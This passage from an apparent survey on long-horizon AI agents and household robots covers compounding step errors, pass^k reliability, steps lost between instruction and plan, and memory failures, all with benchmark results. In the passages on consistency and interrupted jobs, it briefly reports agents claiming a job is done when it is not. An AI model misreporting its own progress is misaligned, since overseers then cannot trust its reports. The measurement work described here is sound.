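Sinha and colleagues isolated this effect by giving language models both the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so the models only had to carry out the plan. The models still failed as the task got longer. Some of that may have been due to the length of the text they had to read, but the content mattered too. A model was more likely to make a mistake when the text contained its own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It means that $p$ in the formula is no longer fixed, because every error lowers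 it for the steps that follow.

Making the models larger did not reduce self-conditioning. Having them write out intermediate reasoning before answering did reduce it, and also allowed them to carry out much longer tasks in one turn. This is encouraging for robots that use reasoning models as planners, but less useful for a VLA that must produce a movement many times a second. The experiments also involved text, where a model's mistakes can't disturb physical objects.

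Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, looked for the same pattern in the records of 2,518 attempts at realistic digital work. The tasks were fixing software, operating a computer through a terminal and analysing biological data, and none involved controlling a robot. For the software and terminal tasks, people judged every step and marked it as wrong if it was a bad decision given what the agent knew at the time and it led away from any solution.

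| | Software engineering (%) | Terminal use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4 | 58.1 |

Self-conditioning is only one possible reason for the jump. Wrong steps would cluster even if none of them caused another, because an agent that has chosen a hopeless approach will take several wrong steps, and difficult tasks produce more errors throughout.

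Rahman and colleagues had language models classify each of 6,967 mistakes as original or as a result of an earlier one. The share of original mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of an attempt to 39% in the last third. Bad actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, were the most common type of mistake, but only 35% of them were original, compared with 69% of reasoning errors. Two models making these classifications agreed reasonably well, though far from perfectly.

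The distinction also helps in reading a robot's record. Suppose an agent fails to grasp a knife, continues as if it were holding the knife, and tries three times to slice a potato. A count of failed actions would show one bad grasp and three bad attempts to slice, but the only problem to fix is the agent's failure to detect the missed grasp.

Clustered mistakes also affect which value of $p$ belongs in the formula. The terminal-use rates in the table imply that about 11% of steps are wrong over a long attempt. If those errors were independent, only 2% of attempts of average length, 33 steps, would contain no mistakes. But the error rate is 5.3% until the agent makes its first mistake, so about 17% of such attempts would contain none. The right $p$ is therefore the success rate of a step when all earlier steps have succeeded. ALFRED's sub-goal test measures this rate, which may be why it predicts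 whole-task success so well.

Agents can recover from a first mistake. In Rahman and colleagues' records, agents went on to solve the task after a mistake in 72% of software-engineering attempts but only 19% of terminal-use ones. They attribute the difference to feedback: a failing software test shows the agent that something is wrong, and a passing one confirms the repair. A robot in a kitchen gets some feedback of this kind, since a stuck drawer stays shut, but it gets none when it puts a cold potato slice on the counter that it should have heated first.

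### Making the same task longer

The comparisons so far are mostly between different tasks, so the longer ones may be harder for reasons other than length. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to control for this by extending tasks they knew to be solvable. They define a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it, so a purchase that requires eight actions is a short task even if an agent takes 50. They lengthened tasks either by inserting extra steps that no agent could avoid or by joining several tasks together.

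Wang and colleagues joined tasks into sets for web browsing, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot with two arms. The robot's tasks involved a red, a blue and a green cube. The model received the cubes' positions and could use four commands: return to the starting pose, move a gripper to a position, close it and open it. It had to write the complete plan before the robot moved, and a person then judged whether the plan had worked. They ran each set of tasks three times.

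| Length | GPT-5-mini (%) | Claude 4 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Second | 40.7 | 25.9 |
| Third | 25.9 | 11.1 |
| Longest | 7.4 | 3.7 |

Success falls much faster here than $p^n$ predicts. The robot had only three cubes, but if GPT-5-mini completed each short task independently 92.6% of the time, its success rate would not drop to 7.4% until it had to chain 34 tasks.

The set-up suggests two reasons for the drop. The model never saw the result of any movement, so it could not correct a cube that had landed slightly off target, and the joined tasks shared the same small space. Wang and colleagues describe a planning error in which a robot tries to stack blocks before clearing the place where the stack should go, which cannot happen when there is only one block to move. Because the model wrote the whole plan beforehand, the drop cannot be explained by the model being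 misled by a record of its failed movements or forgetting what the robot had done. Both models date from 2025, and most current agents look again after each action, so the results are better evidence about planning without feedback than about what robots can do now.

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory errors come to dominate in all four areas as tasks get longer. They used a language model to sort failures into seven categories, and its labels agreed well with a human's on a sample of 40. A failed attempt could belong to several categories, for instance when an agent forgot a restriction and then made a plan that violated it.

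A more direct way to measure the effect of length is to give an agent the same subtask both alone and within a larger project. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) does this with 32 everyday digital projects in a simulated world of 70 web applications. A project can take thousands of steps, and later parts depend on earlier decisions, calculations and files. Models did "substantially worse" on subtasks within complete projects than on the same subtasks in isolation, scored by the same criteria. The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of subtasks with minimal supporting software and 38.5% with more, and no model finished a whole project.

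Such a gap can arise in two ways. An agent may receive a wrong figure from its own earlier work, so it gets the wrong answer even if it does the current subtask perfectly. Or it may have everything it needs but handle it badly amid the record of thousands of previous steps. A robot faces both problems. It may heat a slice correctly after slicing the wrong vegetable, or it may have the right slice on the table but lose track of which one is hot.

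### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A household robot also has to repeat the same task on many days, and its chances of success multiply across those attempts too. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, the probability that it succeeds eight times in a row is $0.8^8$, or about 17%.

Researchers measure this kind of consistency with pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which the makers of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, introduced in 2024. It is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of $k$ attempts, averaged over tasks. If the agent tries each of $M$ tasks $n$ times and succeeds $c_i$ times on task $i$, the estimate is

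$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \binom{c_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For a single task, pass^k is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts in which every attempt succeeded. If eight of ten attempts succeed, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is about 62%. The similarly named pass@k instead counts a task as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

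Agents with the same average success can differ widely in pass^k, the chance of succeeding at a task on all k attempts. An agent that succeeds at every task 80% of the time has a pass^8 of 17%, while one that always succeeds at four tasks out of five and never at the fifth has a pass^8 of 80%. The second agent is much easier to use because its owner can learn which task to avoid. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 15 of 20 ALFRED tasks with one attempt at each, which is consistent with either pattern. Its pass^8 on those tasks could be about 10% under the first pattern or 75% under the second.

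Few tests of embodied agents include the repeated attempts needed to tell the difference, and some of those that include them count only the best attempt. *γ-Scape* (2026), a benchmark for mobile robots, gives each system three valid trials per task and keeps the best result. The top system scores 21.8%. Its average success rate across all trials could be as low as about 7%, if it succeeded only once on each task it solved, or as high as 21.8%, if it succeeded every time on those tasks.

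Wang and colleagues report only the average and spread of three runs of their robot experiment, but these figures match what nine tasks per run would produce. If each run used the same nine tasks, GPT-5-mini solved zero, three and four of them at the third length. Its average was 25.9%, but its pass^3 was zero because it solved no task in all three runs. At the second length, it solved two, four and five tasks, so at most two were solved every time. Its pass^3 was therefore no higher than 22%, against an average of 40.7%.

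Developers of office software have begun to set a stricter standard. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which checks the records an agent leaves behind and tests whether the agent can do the same job 20 times in a row. To have even a 50% chance of passing, an agent would need a 96.6% chance of succeeding on each attempt. Each of those attempts starts from a clean copy of the data, but a robot in a real kitchen starts its second attempt with the room as the first one left it, perhaps with the knife still on the wrong counter.

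## How steps are lost between the instruction and the plan

An agent can lose a step before it moves at all, if its plan never contains that step. The instruction "put a hot potato slice on the counter" can go wrong in at least four ways:

| Mistake | What the agent plans | Does the kitchen stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a clause | Slices and heats the potato, then stops | No |
| Drops the modifier "hot" | Puts a cold slice on the counter | No |
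| Does not infer that it needs a knife | Tries to slice the potato with empty hands | Yes |
| Gets the order wrong | Puts the slice on the counter, then heats it and leaves it in the microwave | No |

When the kitchen stops the agent, the failed action at least shows that something is missing. The other three plans run smoothly to the end. (Some ordering mistakes do get blocked, such as putting the slice in the microwave before opening the door.)

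### Turning words into goal conditions

Some agents first translate the instruction into a list of goal conditions and then plan how to meet them. *Generate-then-Rank* (Lei and Liang, 2026) gives the example "wash dishes with dishwasher". The correct list has five conditions: the dishwasher is closed, it is on, and it holds the plate, the cup and the dish soap. If the soap is missing from the list, the list is still valid input for planning software, which will produce a plan for washing dishes without soap.

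The example comes from a benchmark that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Embodied Agent Interface*. It tests the stages of planning separately, on household tasks from two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The model receives a written description of the room, so vision plays no part. The score for a list of goal conditions combines precision $P$, the share of listed conditions that the task really requires, with recall $R$, the share of required conditions that appear on the list:

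$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet left out about one required condition in six on BEHAVIOR (84% recall) and three in ten on VirtualHome (70% recall). Its overall score on VirtualHome was only 33% because just 22% of the conditions it listed were required. Models often listed intermediate steps as final goals. For a task about having a drink, GPT-4o included an open freezer among the conditions that must hold at the end.

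All the models made some of the same mistakes. When asked to serve a meal, they put the chicken on the table instead of on a plate, because people say "put the chicken on the table". For "cleaning sneakers", they all left out the condition that the shoes end up on the floor, which a person might well miss too.

Turning an instruction into a plan depends partly on knowing what a benchmark counts as a goal. After Lei and Liang trained a small model on 274 examples, its score on 68 tasks of kinds not in the training examples rose from 26% to 72%.

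### Actions that nobody mentions

Li and colleagues also gave models the correct goal and asked for a sequence of actions, which separates planning errors from reading errors. They sorted the faults into four main categories:

- *Missing step*: an action's precondition does not hold, for example because the model takes something from a box without opening it.
- *Extra step*: the model tries to achieve something that is already true, such as opening the same box twice.
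- *Wrong order*: the actions come in an order that does not work.
- *Affordance error*: the object does not allow the action, as when the model tries to grasp something ungraspable.

They put the overall rate of errors in these plans at 45.2%, including 19.5% for missing steps and 14.2% for extra ones. The rates varied greatly between models. These are the results on BEHAVIOR's 100 tasks, as percentages of all plans:

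| Model (2024) | Missing step | Extra step | Wrong order | Affordance error | Plan runs | Goal met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 38 | 6 | 15 | 3 | 42 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 53 | 47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 69 | 60 |
| o1-preview | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 91 | 81 |

The last two columns matter for skipped steps because the simulator reports a missing step only if its absence makes a later action impossible. A plan that leaves out the heating would run without an error and then fail to meet the goal. Of GPT-4o's 53 failures, 47 were plans that could not run and six were plans that ran but missed the goal. o1-preview, which had been trained to reason before answering, had nine failures of the first kind and ten of the second. Better planners fail less often overall, but a larger share of their failures produce no error.

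These figures are out of date. *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a public challenge based on the benchmark, which 58 teams entered in late 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a baseline with no special preparation, met the goal in 72% of BEHAVIOR tasks and 68% of VirtualHome tasks. The winning team reached 98% and 83%. On BEHAVIOR, 99% of its plans ran, so detectable missing steps can have spoiled at most 1%. On VirtualHome, 94% ran but only 83% met the goal, so about two-thirds of the failures were silent.

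The challenge winners had a larger model write plans, ran the benchmark's own checker on them, and returned the errors for correction up to eight times. They then trained small models on the corrected plans. One with only 0.6 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, scored close to the maximum on BEHAVIOR. This is good evidence that a model can learn one simulator's unstated rules, such as opening the fridge before putting the milk in, but weaker evidence that it would know what to do in a kitchen with different rules. Systems fitted less successfully to the benchmark still score much lower. *ReCAPA* (2026) describes a system designed to keep early mistakes from spreading. When tested on dividing BEHAVIOR tasks into sub-goals, it met the goal in 53% of them. The challenge winners reached 97% on that test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 59% without preparation.

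### Which instructions get misread

People's requests can be ambiguous, unlike goals written in a formal language. *RoboAgent* (Xu, Zheng and Mu, 2026) examines every failure of its agent on EB-ALFRED and the visual version of ALFWorld. The instructions in EB-ALFRED were written by people or expanded by GPT models, while those in ALFWorld follow fixed templates. The agent is a single model with three billion parameters. It acts in turn as a scheduler, which reads the instruction and decides what comes next, and as five helpers, which search, recognise objects, describe the scene, choose actions and summarise results.

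| Cause of failure | EB-ALFRED (%) | ALFWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise or match the object | About 50 | 43 |
| Ran out of steps while searching | Not listed | 20 |
| Misread the instruction | 18 | 0 |
| Low-level control, including simulator faults | 17 | 20 |
| Ambiguous instruction | 9 | 0 |
| Ignored a precondition | 3 | 17 |
| Misreported what earlier actions had done | 1 | 0 |

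The agent completed 67% of EB-ALFRED's 300 tasks. Misread instructions accounted for about 18 of its failures, or 6% of all tasks. The agent typically misread instructions because of complicated sentence structure, irrelevant information or long descriptions of objects. In one example, the instruction described an object by the light it gives, but the scheduler left that detail out of its request to the helpers, so they had an incomplete description of what to look for.

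The 18% probably understates the trouble with language. In some of the first-row cases, a helper saw the object but did not understand the phrase describing it, and once it chose a soap bottle when it needed a towel. The ambiguous cases resulted from the wording of the instruction, since "bottle" could mean a soap bottle or a spray bottle, and "table" a dining table or a side table.

The agent had more trouble with indirect wording than with length. It completed 80% of EB-ALFRED's long-horizon tasks, its best result on any of the six subsets, but only 48% of the tasks that require common sense to work out what the person means. Each subset has 50 tasks, so the gap is 16 tasks, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

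On ALFWorld, Xu and colleagues attributed no failures to misreading, as you would expect when every instruction names its object in a familiar pattern. Ignored preconditions were more common there. Based on the percentages, they accounted for five of the 30 failures in 134 tasks. Heating often failed when the microwave was open, a rule peculiar to that simulator.

### Following the words or following habit

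An agent may also complete a task without paying much attention to the instruction. Akula, Gella and colleagues (2022) tested this in *ALFRED-L* with six versions of networks trained on ALFRED. E.T., an end-to-end network trained with extra artificial examples, did best in familiar rooms, completing 44.7% of tasks.

Researchers first retrained E.T. with only the goal sentence and no step-by-step directions. Its success rate in familiar rooms fell by a relative 1%, to about 44%. When they instead deleted only the words for directions and positions, without retraining, it fell by a relative 21%, to about 35%. The smaller deletion may have done more damage because the network had no chance to adapt to the shortened instructions. Many failures occurred when the agent tried to pick something up or put it down while it should still have been walking, and this happened more often after the deletions.

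Without images, success fell to zero.

Akula and colleagues then changed what the instructions asked for. They built 1,024 new test cases from ALFRED's validation tasks in three ways:

1. They removed every instruction to handle an object, so that the agent only had to walk the route.
2. They added an instruction at the end to walk back to an earlier place. After taking a box to a lamp and switching the lamp on, for example, the agent had to return to the shelf.
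3. They added two or more such instructions.

These are the success rates for the same version of E.T.:

| Test | Seen rooms (%) | Unseen rooms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original ALFRED tasks | 44.7 | 6.5 |
| Walking only | 51.3 | 19.6 |
| One extra walk back | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| Several extra walks back | 7.8 | 1.9 |

Walking back should not have been difficult. Phrases such as "go back" appear in thousands of the training instructions, and the network completed 80% of ordinary walks in seen rooms when tested on them separately. If it had added one more walk to the tasks it could already do, it would have completed about $0.447 \times 0.8$, or 36%, instead of 9%. Even 9% overstates the network's ability, since Akula and colleagues attribute the successes to cases where the agent's usual stopping place happened to be close enough to the new destination.

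ALFRED's demonstrations always end with the agent handling an object, and these 2022 networks had apparently learned to end there too. An agent in this experiment could leave out a plainly stated final step because no training task had ended that way. The result may not apply to a general-purpose model that has never practised ALFRED's sequences. But Chen and Chen's tests found the same habit in later agents trained on ALFWorld.

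### Filling in a template

Designers can also deliberately build fixed sequences of steps into an agent. FILM, for example, has a template for each of ALFRED's seven task types. With a template such as "Heat some ⟨object⟩ and put it in ⟨receptacle⟩", the agent only has to fill in two blanks, and a fixed sequence supplies any prerequisite that the instruction leaves out.

When an agent plans by filling in a template, missing one word can remove several steps. If it overlooks "hot", it chooses the template for only moving an object, and the plan omits all seven or so microwave actions. The plan also omits any instruction the template has no blank for. A template for heating and placing an object, for example, has no blank for "use the blue plate", "wash the knife afterwards" or "only if the oven is off".

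A task can use only familiar actions and still fit none of ALFRED's seven types, as with "Transfer one hot tomato and one cold tomato to the side table." Xu and colleagues created 20 types that combine the original seven to give their scheduler more varied practice, but their agent still did poorly outside ALFRED. On EB-Habitat, a benchmark with different rooms and tasks, it completed 22% of tasks, about the same as two other agents trained on ALFRED, while GPT-4o completed 59% without special training. Unfamiliar-looking objects explain some of that gap, but they cannot explain the result on a text-only test in VirtualHome, where the agent met 22% of goal conditions and GPT-4 met 37%.

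The human instructions are not entirely reliable either. When Xu and colleagues had a language model extract the objects from about 20,000 ALFRED instructions, they discarded roughly a quarter because the objects did not match the task. Some of those mismatches may be the language model's mistakes, but in others the annotator described the wrong thing, and an agent that followed the instruction would fail.

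### Does a long list cause omissions by itself?

The clearest evidence of how steps are lost at this stage comes from writing tasks, where researchers can add instructions without also lengthening a robot's physical task. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included 68% of them, and most errors at such high word counts were omissions.

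Newer models soon passed that limit. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*. The newer models included all 500 words. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit some at about 750, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% of 5,000.

The same model, GPT-5.5, had trouble with seven instructions when they were harder to follow. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models short writing tasks with up to 12 requirements, such as avoiding a certain letter, using exactly three paragraphs and keeping every word under a certain length. GPT-5.5 did best, but it met all the requirements less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below half at three requirements or fewer.

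The odds multiply, as they do over the steps of a long task, and the model also gets worse at each item as the list grows. Averaged over the models, the chance of meeting any one requirement when there are $k$ of them was close to

$$72\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

The success rate falls from 72% with one requirement to 41% with eight. Vasileva checked that the longer lists did not contain harder requirements, so the number of requirements itself has an effect. The effect was about twice as strong for requirements on text structure as for those on individual words.

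*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) further isolated the effect of the number of instructions by using unrelated rules of the same form, each of which replaced one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could handle about 37 rules while making 95% of replacements correctly. In ordinary use, instructions also conflict with each other, and *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that growing conflict explains an important part of the decline in performance as instructions are added.

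The number of sub-goals alone probably explains few omissions on tasks like ALFRED's. Five or ten is well below the number at which current models start to omit simple items, and a planner can deal with sub-goals one at a time, whereas a report has to satisfy every requirement at once. Standing rules such as "keep the fridge closed", "use only the clean board" and "don't wake the baby" are a greater risk because they apply throughout the job, much like the requirements that gave Vasileva's models trouble.

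### What the remedies leave out

*AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark of long instructions for software agents, recommends breaking the task into explicit steps, but a model can leave one out when it writes them. On BEHAVIOR, Claude 3.5 Sonnet met the goal in 60% of tasks when it wrote actions and 39% when it wrote sub-goals. In Vasileva's writing tasks, planning before answering did not increase the number of requirements that models could handle.

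Xu and colleagues compared their scheduler and helpers with a plain planner built on the same model. With full training, the divided version completed 68.6% of ALFWorld tasks and the plain one 48.5%. Most of the difference came from training. After learning only from demonstrations, the divided version scored 42.5% and the plain one 40.3%. The divided version then improved to 59.7% with DAgger-style corrections to each helper's mistakes, which the plain planner did not receive. Dividing the work made it possible to correct the helpers separately, but it does not restore a word that the scheduler has already dropped.

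Checking the plan against preconditions works well for the omissions it can detect. One team in the 2025 challenge had a language model study past errors and write rules such as "If CLOSED: OPEN before interacting". Another had its model check a list of containers, tools and instruments before proposing each step. When writing sub-goals, the two teams' systems met the goal in 79% and 80% of BEHAVIOR tasks, compared with 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro without such preparation, although both teams also used other techniques. A third team raised its success at writing actions from 79% to 85% just by generating several plans and choosing one.

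None of these checks would flag a cold potato slice on the counter as an error. Even a planner that enforces formal rules on every action, like the one in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), must start with the right goal. That system takes its goals from the benchmark's annotations, so its results do not show how well it would perform if it had to work out those goals from the instructions.

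Checking the goal is harder. Lei and Liang had their trained model write several lists of conditions for each instruction and then learn to prefer the more complete ones. This raised the score from 72% to 74%, though always choosing the best list would have raised it to 82%. For writing tasks, Elder and colleagues repaired the model's answers and gained up to seven percentage points with two instructions and up to four with ten. Vasileva found that self-correction let models handle one or two more requirements.

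The remaining option is for the robot to ask the person what they meant, which *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends over guessing. ALFRED and EB-ALFRED cannot measure how much this helps, since neither gives the agent an action for asking questions. In Xu and colleagues' failure counts, ambiguous wording caused 9% of failures on EB-ALFRED. If a question had resolved every such case and nothing else had gone wrong, success would have risen from 67% to about 70%. The gain could be larger in a home, where requests are often vaguer than a benchmark's.

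Questions help only when the agent detects that it is unsure, and an agent that has overlooked "hot" in a request for a hot potato has no reason to ask about it. It could instead read its goal conditions back before starting, which would give the person a chance to notice the missing word, but the person would then have to listen to a list for every request, even a simple one.

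## How agents lose track of what they have done

An agent with a complete plan can still skip a step if it loses track of how far through the plan it is. It can often tell from what it sees, such as a sliced potato or an open drawer. But a hot slice of potato looks much like a cold one, so the agent needs some record of having heated it.

### Acting on the current view alone

Suppose an agent chooses every action only from what its camera shows at that moment. It stands at the microwave holding a potato slice, and the view is the same whether or not it has already heated the slice. It heats the slice with probability $q$ and otherwise carries it to the counter. After each heating, it takes the slice out, faces the same view and makes the same choice with the same odds. The probability that it heats the slice exactly $k$ times is

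$$P(k) = q^k(1-q)$$

It therefore skips the heating with probability $1-q$, and it heats the slice $q/(1-q)$ times on average.

| $q$ | Skips the heating | Average number of heatings | Heats exactly once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 9 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 99 | 1% |

As $q$ rises, the agent skips heating the slice less often but repeats it more often. No value of $q$ gives the agent more than a 25% chance of heating the slice exactly once. At $q = 0.99$, with about seven actions per heating, roughly a quarter of attempts would reach ALFRED's limit of 1,000 steps. The agent could avoid both errors by remembering only whether it has heated the slice.

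This illustration is simplified, since two real views are never identical and many agents retain something of what came before. Memory also matters less for steps that leave a visible trace. Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboMME* that robots can do well on most manipulation benchmarks using only the current view, because they can tell from the objects what to do next.

### ALFRED's progress monitors

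Shridhar and colleagues tried to help their network tell the two microwave views apart by training it to estimate its own progress. At each step, it produced two extra numbers between 0 and 1:

- *Time elapsed.* The correct answer is $t/T$, where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the length of the demonstration. After 25 actions of a 50-action demonstration, it is 0.5.
- *Sub-goals completed.* The correct answer is the number of sub-goals the expert has finished, divided by the total. After four of the potato task's 11 sub-goals, it is 4/11.

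Training penalised the squared difference between each estimate and the correct answer, in addition to the usual penalty for choosing the wrong action. To produce the estimates, the network had to store information about progress in its memory of 512 numbers. It could also use that stored information to choose actions, though it did not use the estimates themselves.

The gains were small. In seen test rooms, task success rose from 2.1% to 3.0% with the first monitor, 3.8% with the second and 4.0% with both. With both, the agent succeeded in about 61 of 1,533 attempts, up from 32 with neither. In unseen rooms, success stayed at about half a percent. Path-weighted success in seen rooms rose from 1% to 2%. Shridhar and colleagues suggest that the monitors may have reduced repeated actions and helped the network decide when to stop.

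Elapsed time is also a poor measure of progress once something goes wrong. An agent that has spent 25 actions looking for the knife has taken half as many actions as the expert took for the whole task, but has made no progress. The training demonstrations include no such searches.

### Memory in vision-language-action models

Some modern VLAs closely resemble the agent in the microwave calculation. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2026) note in *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* that OpenVLA, a widely used model, receives one image at a time. The longest fixed window among the models they reviewed holds 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds at their benchmark's ten control steps per second.

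The benchmark has 90 simulated tasks for a robot arm, and 80 of them hide information that the robot needs later. In one, the robot sees a coloured cube, which then disappears, and has to pick the cube of the same colour from a group. Cherepanov and colleagues trained π0.5, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, on 14 tasks and gave it only the current images and the position of the arm. It succeeded in 21.1% of attempts.

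In seven of those tasks, the robot had to choose among equally likely candidates. It succeeded in 33 of 140 attempts, while random guessing followed by flawless movement would have produced about 35. You would expect this score from a robot that cannot remember the colour, but one that chose slightly better than chance and sometimes fumbled the cube could get the same score.

Adding memory can help a lot. In a related project, Cherepanov and colleagues gave a version of OpenVLA a recurrent memory, a fixed-size summary that the model updates as it works. Average success rose from 42% to 84% on five tasks it had trained on and from 7% to 23% on 18 new ones. The benchmark's "checklist" tasks are the most relevant to housework, because the robot has to test several items in any order and remember which ones it has tested and what it found. Cherepanov and colleagues did not test π0.5 on these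 tasks.

Dai and colleagues compared different kinds of memory by building 14 versions of π0.5 and testing them on 16 tabletop tasks. The tasks include moving a cube a given number of times, finding a cube after its cover has swapped places with another cover, and copying a movement from a video. The table shows success rates for all tasks and for three that involve counting.

| What the VLA receives besides the current view | All tasks (%) | Move a cube N times (%) | Swing a cube N times (%) | Stop a moving cube on its Nth pass (%) |
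|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 42.9 | 35.6 | 6.7 |
| Best recurrent summary | 22.4 | 63.8 | 41.3 | 4.0 |
| Sub-goals written by another model | 32.7 | 92.7 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Images sampled evenly from the whole attempt | 44.5 | 87.3 | 92.0 | 42.0 |
| Correct sub-goals from the simulator | 84.1 | 100 | 100 | 49.7 |

For the third row, a second model took the current image and its earlier sub-goals as input and wrote the next sub-goal, including the object's position in the image. This worked well for moving a cube several times, where the list of past sub-goals serves as a count. But on the swinging task, the robot did much worse than with no memory. It succeeded every time when given correct sub-goals, so the problem was the sub-goals the second model wrote.

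Sampled images worked better for swinging and for tasks that depended on timing or the shape of a movement. Dai and colleagues found a similar pattern with a physical robot. In 40 attempts with each version, it succeeded four times without memory, 19 times with written sub-goals and 25 times with sampled images. Written sub-goals were better for putting a given number of fruits in place (nine successes out of ten, against six with images), and sampled images were better for copying a drawn pattern (eight out of ten, against two with sub-goals).

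Recurrent memory doubled the success rate in Cherepanov and colleagues' project but did poorly in Dai and colleagues' study. Dai and colleagues suspect that adding a few recurrent layers to an already trained vision-language-action (VLA) model made training unstable. How developers build and train a memory may therefore matter as much as its type.

Newer systems have surpassed these results. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), which uses video as the robot's memory, reports 88.3% on RoboMME. People scored 90.5%, but they only had to choose the next step from a list while software controlled the robot's movements. VLAs now have enough memory for most tabletop tasks of this kind, which last about 480 control steps on average.

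### Keeping track of a long job

Longer jobs depend more on the planner's memory. *MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) tests that memory separately from vision and movement. Its simulated jobs, such as sorting laundry, making coffee and delivering objects, involve one to three robots. The planner calls skills such as "take", "put" and "clean", and receives written reports of what the robots found and which skills succeeded. At each decision, it can assign skills to free robots, answer the user or wait. The robots work at the same time, so a new instruction may arrive while one of them is halfway through a job.

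The planner has to remember its goals, including any it has suspended, and the rules the user has set along the way. For example, the user may say early on where to store a certain kind of object and later expect the planner to put new ones there without being told again.

Bernat and colleagues wrote 99 basic tasks and turned them into 1,254 test episodes. Some episodes run without trouble. In others, the user changes the assignment, skills fail and objects go undetected, or an urgent request interrupts the work. Some combine several of these problems. Each episode comes in three wordings.

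They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model with four billion parameters, on 261,646 examples of correct decisions. Before training, the model completed 2.4% of the shortest tasks and none of the longest. The table shows its results after training. Task length is the number of skills in the expert's solution. The last column gives the success rate per skill implied by the observed result, assuming that skills succeed independently and that every task is of middling length for its group.

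| Task length in skills | Task success (%) | Average share of sub-goals completed (%) | Implied success per skill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 72.7 | 80.4 | 97.5 |
| 16–30 | 39.3 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 31–45 | 32.4 | 52.7 | 97.1 |
| 46–65 | 30.0 | 53.4 | 97.9 |
| 66–90 | 21.9 | 37.2 | 98.1 |

The implied success rate per skill is roughly 98% for both the shortest and the longest tasks. Multiplying that rate over more steps would produce about the same fall, from 72.7% to 21.9%, even if the planner's memory did not get worse as the job went on. Memory could still be getting worse, because the groups contain different tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks raises success on long ones above what the formula predicts, which could hide a decline. Memory lapses may also cause some of the failures that occur on roughly 2% of skills.

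Bernat and colleagues ran a more direct test by removing part of the planner's history. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with no special training for these tasks. On episodes without added trouble, it succeeded 5.7% of the time (about 17 of 297 episodes) with the full available history, 3.0% (about nine) with the last 32 messages and 1.0% (about three) with the last eight. The numbers are small, but a drop from 17 to three is unlikely to be chance. The model was evidently using information from much earlier in the job.

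Another experiment replaced the history with a description of the task state. One copy of gpt-oss-20b updated the description, and a second copy used it to choose actions. The first copy either wrote a new paragraph at every step or kept a structured list, adding facts and adding or removing goals. Both versions did worse than a single copy that read the full history. When the simulator instead supplied an accurate list of completed and remaining goals, the model choosing actions did better than with the full history.

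An accurate record therefore helped, but the model could not maintain one. Bernat and colleagues read through the attempts and found two recurring problems. The first copy left things out, and the second copy had no way to recover them. Keeping a structured list current was also difficult for a model that had not been trained to do it.

### Returning to an interrupted job

An interruption is a severe test of memory because the agent has to leave a job unfinished, do something else and then go back. Usually nothing in the new job reminds it to return.

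Bernat and colleagues examined how planners handled interruptions when several robots were working. GPT-6.1 Sol never reassigned or cancelled the wrong robot in the cases they could check, but it resumed and completed only 12 of 21 suspended jobs. With so few cases, its true completion rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 76%. The trained Qwen model reassigned or cancelled robots incorrectly in 22 of 27 cases and completed none of its 12 suspended jobs.

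The small model's training included interruptions, so its main difficulty seems to be keeping track of several robots. On episodes without added trouble, it completed 67.6% of single-robot tasks but only 11.4% of multi-robot ones. GPT-6.1 Sol completed about 74% of each.

Across the four models that Bernat and colleagues compared, 61% to 65% of failures ended with the planner replying in words when it should have acted, running out of time, or no longer making progress. They consider this consistent with planners forgetting their commitments, as when a planner reports that it has finished while a suspended job remains. But the failure labels record only how an attempt ended, so they don't prove that forgetting was the cause.

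### Having the history and misreading it

An agent can also have all the relevant information and misunderstand it. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) attributed 43.8% of failures on ALFRED to misunderstood history and 10.4% to missing history. These percentages match 21 and five failures out of 48. In this sample, storing more history would have addressed far fewer failures than helping the agent interpret the history it already had.

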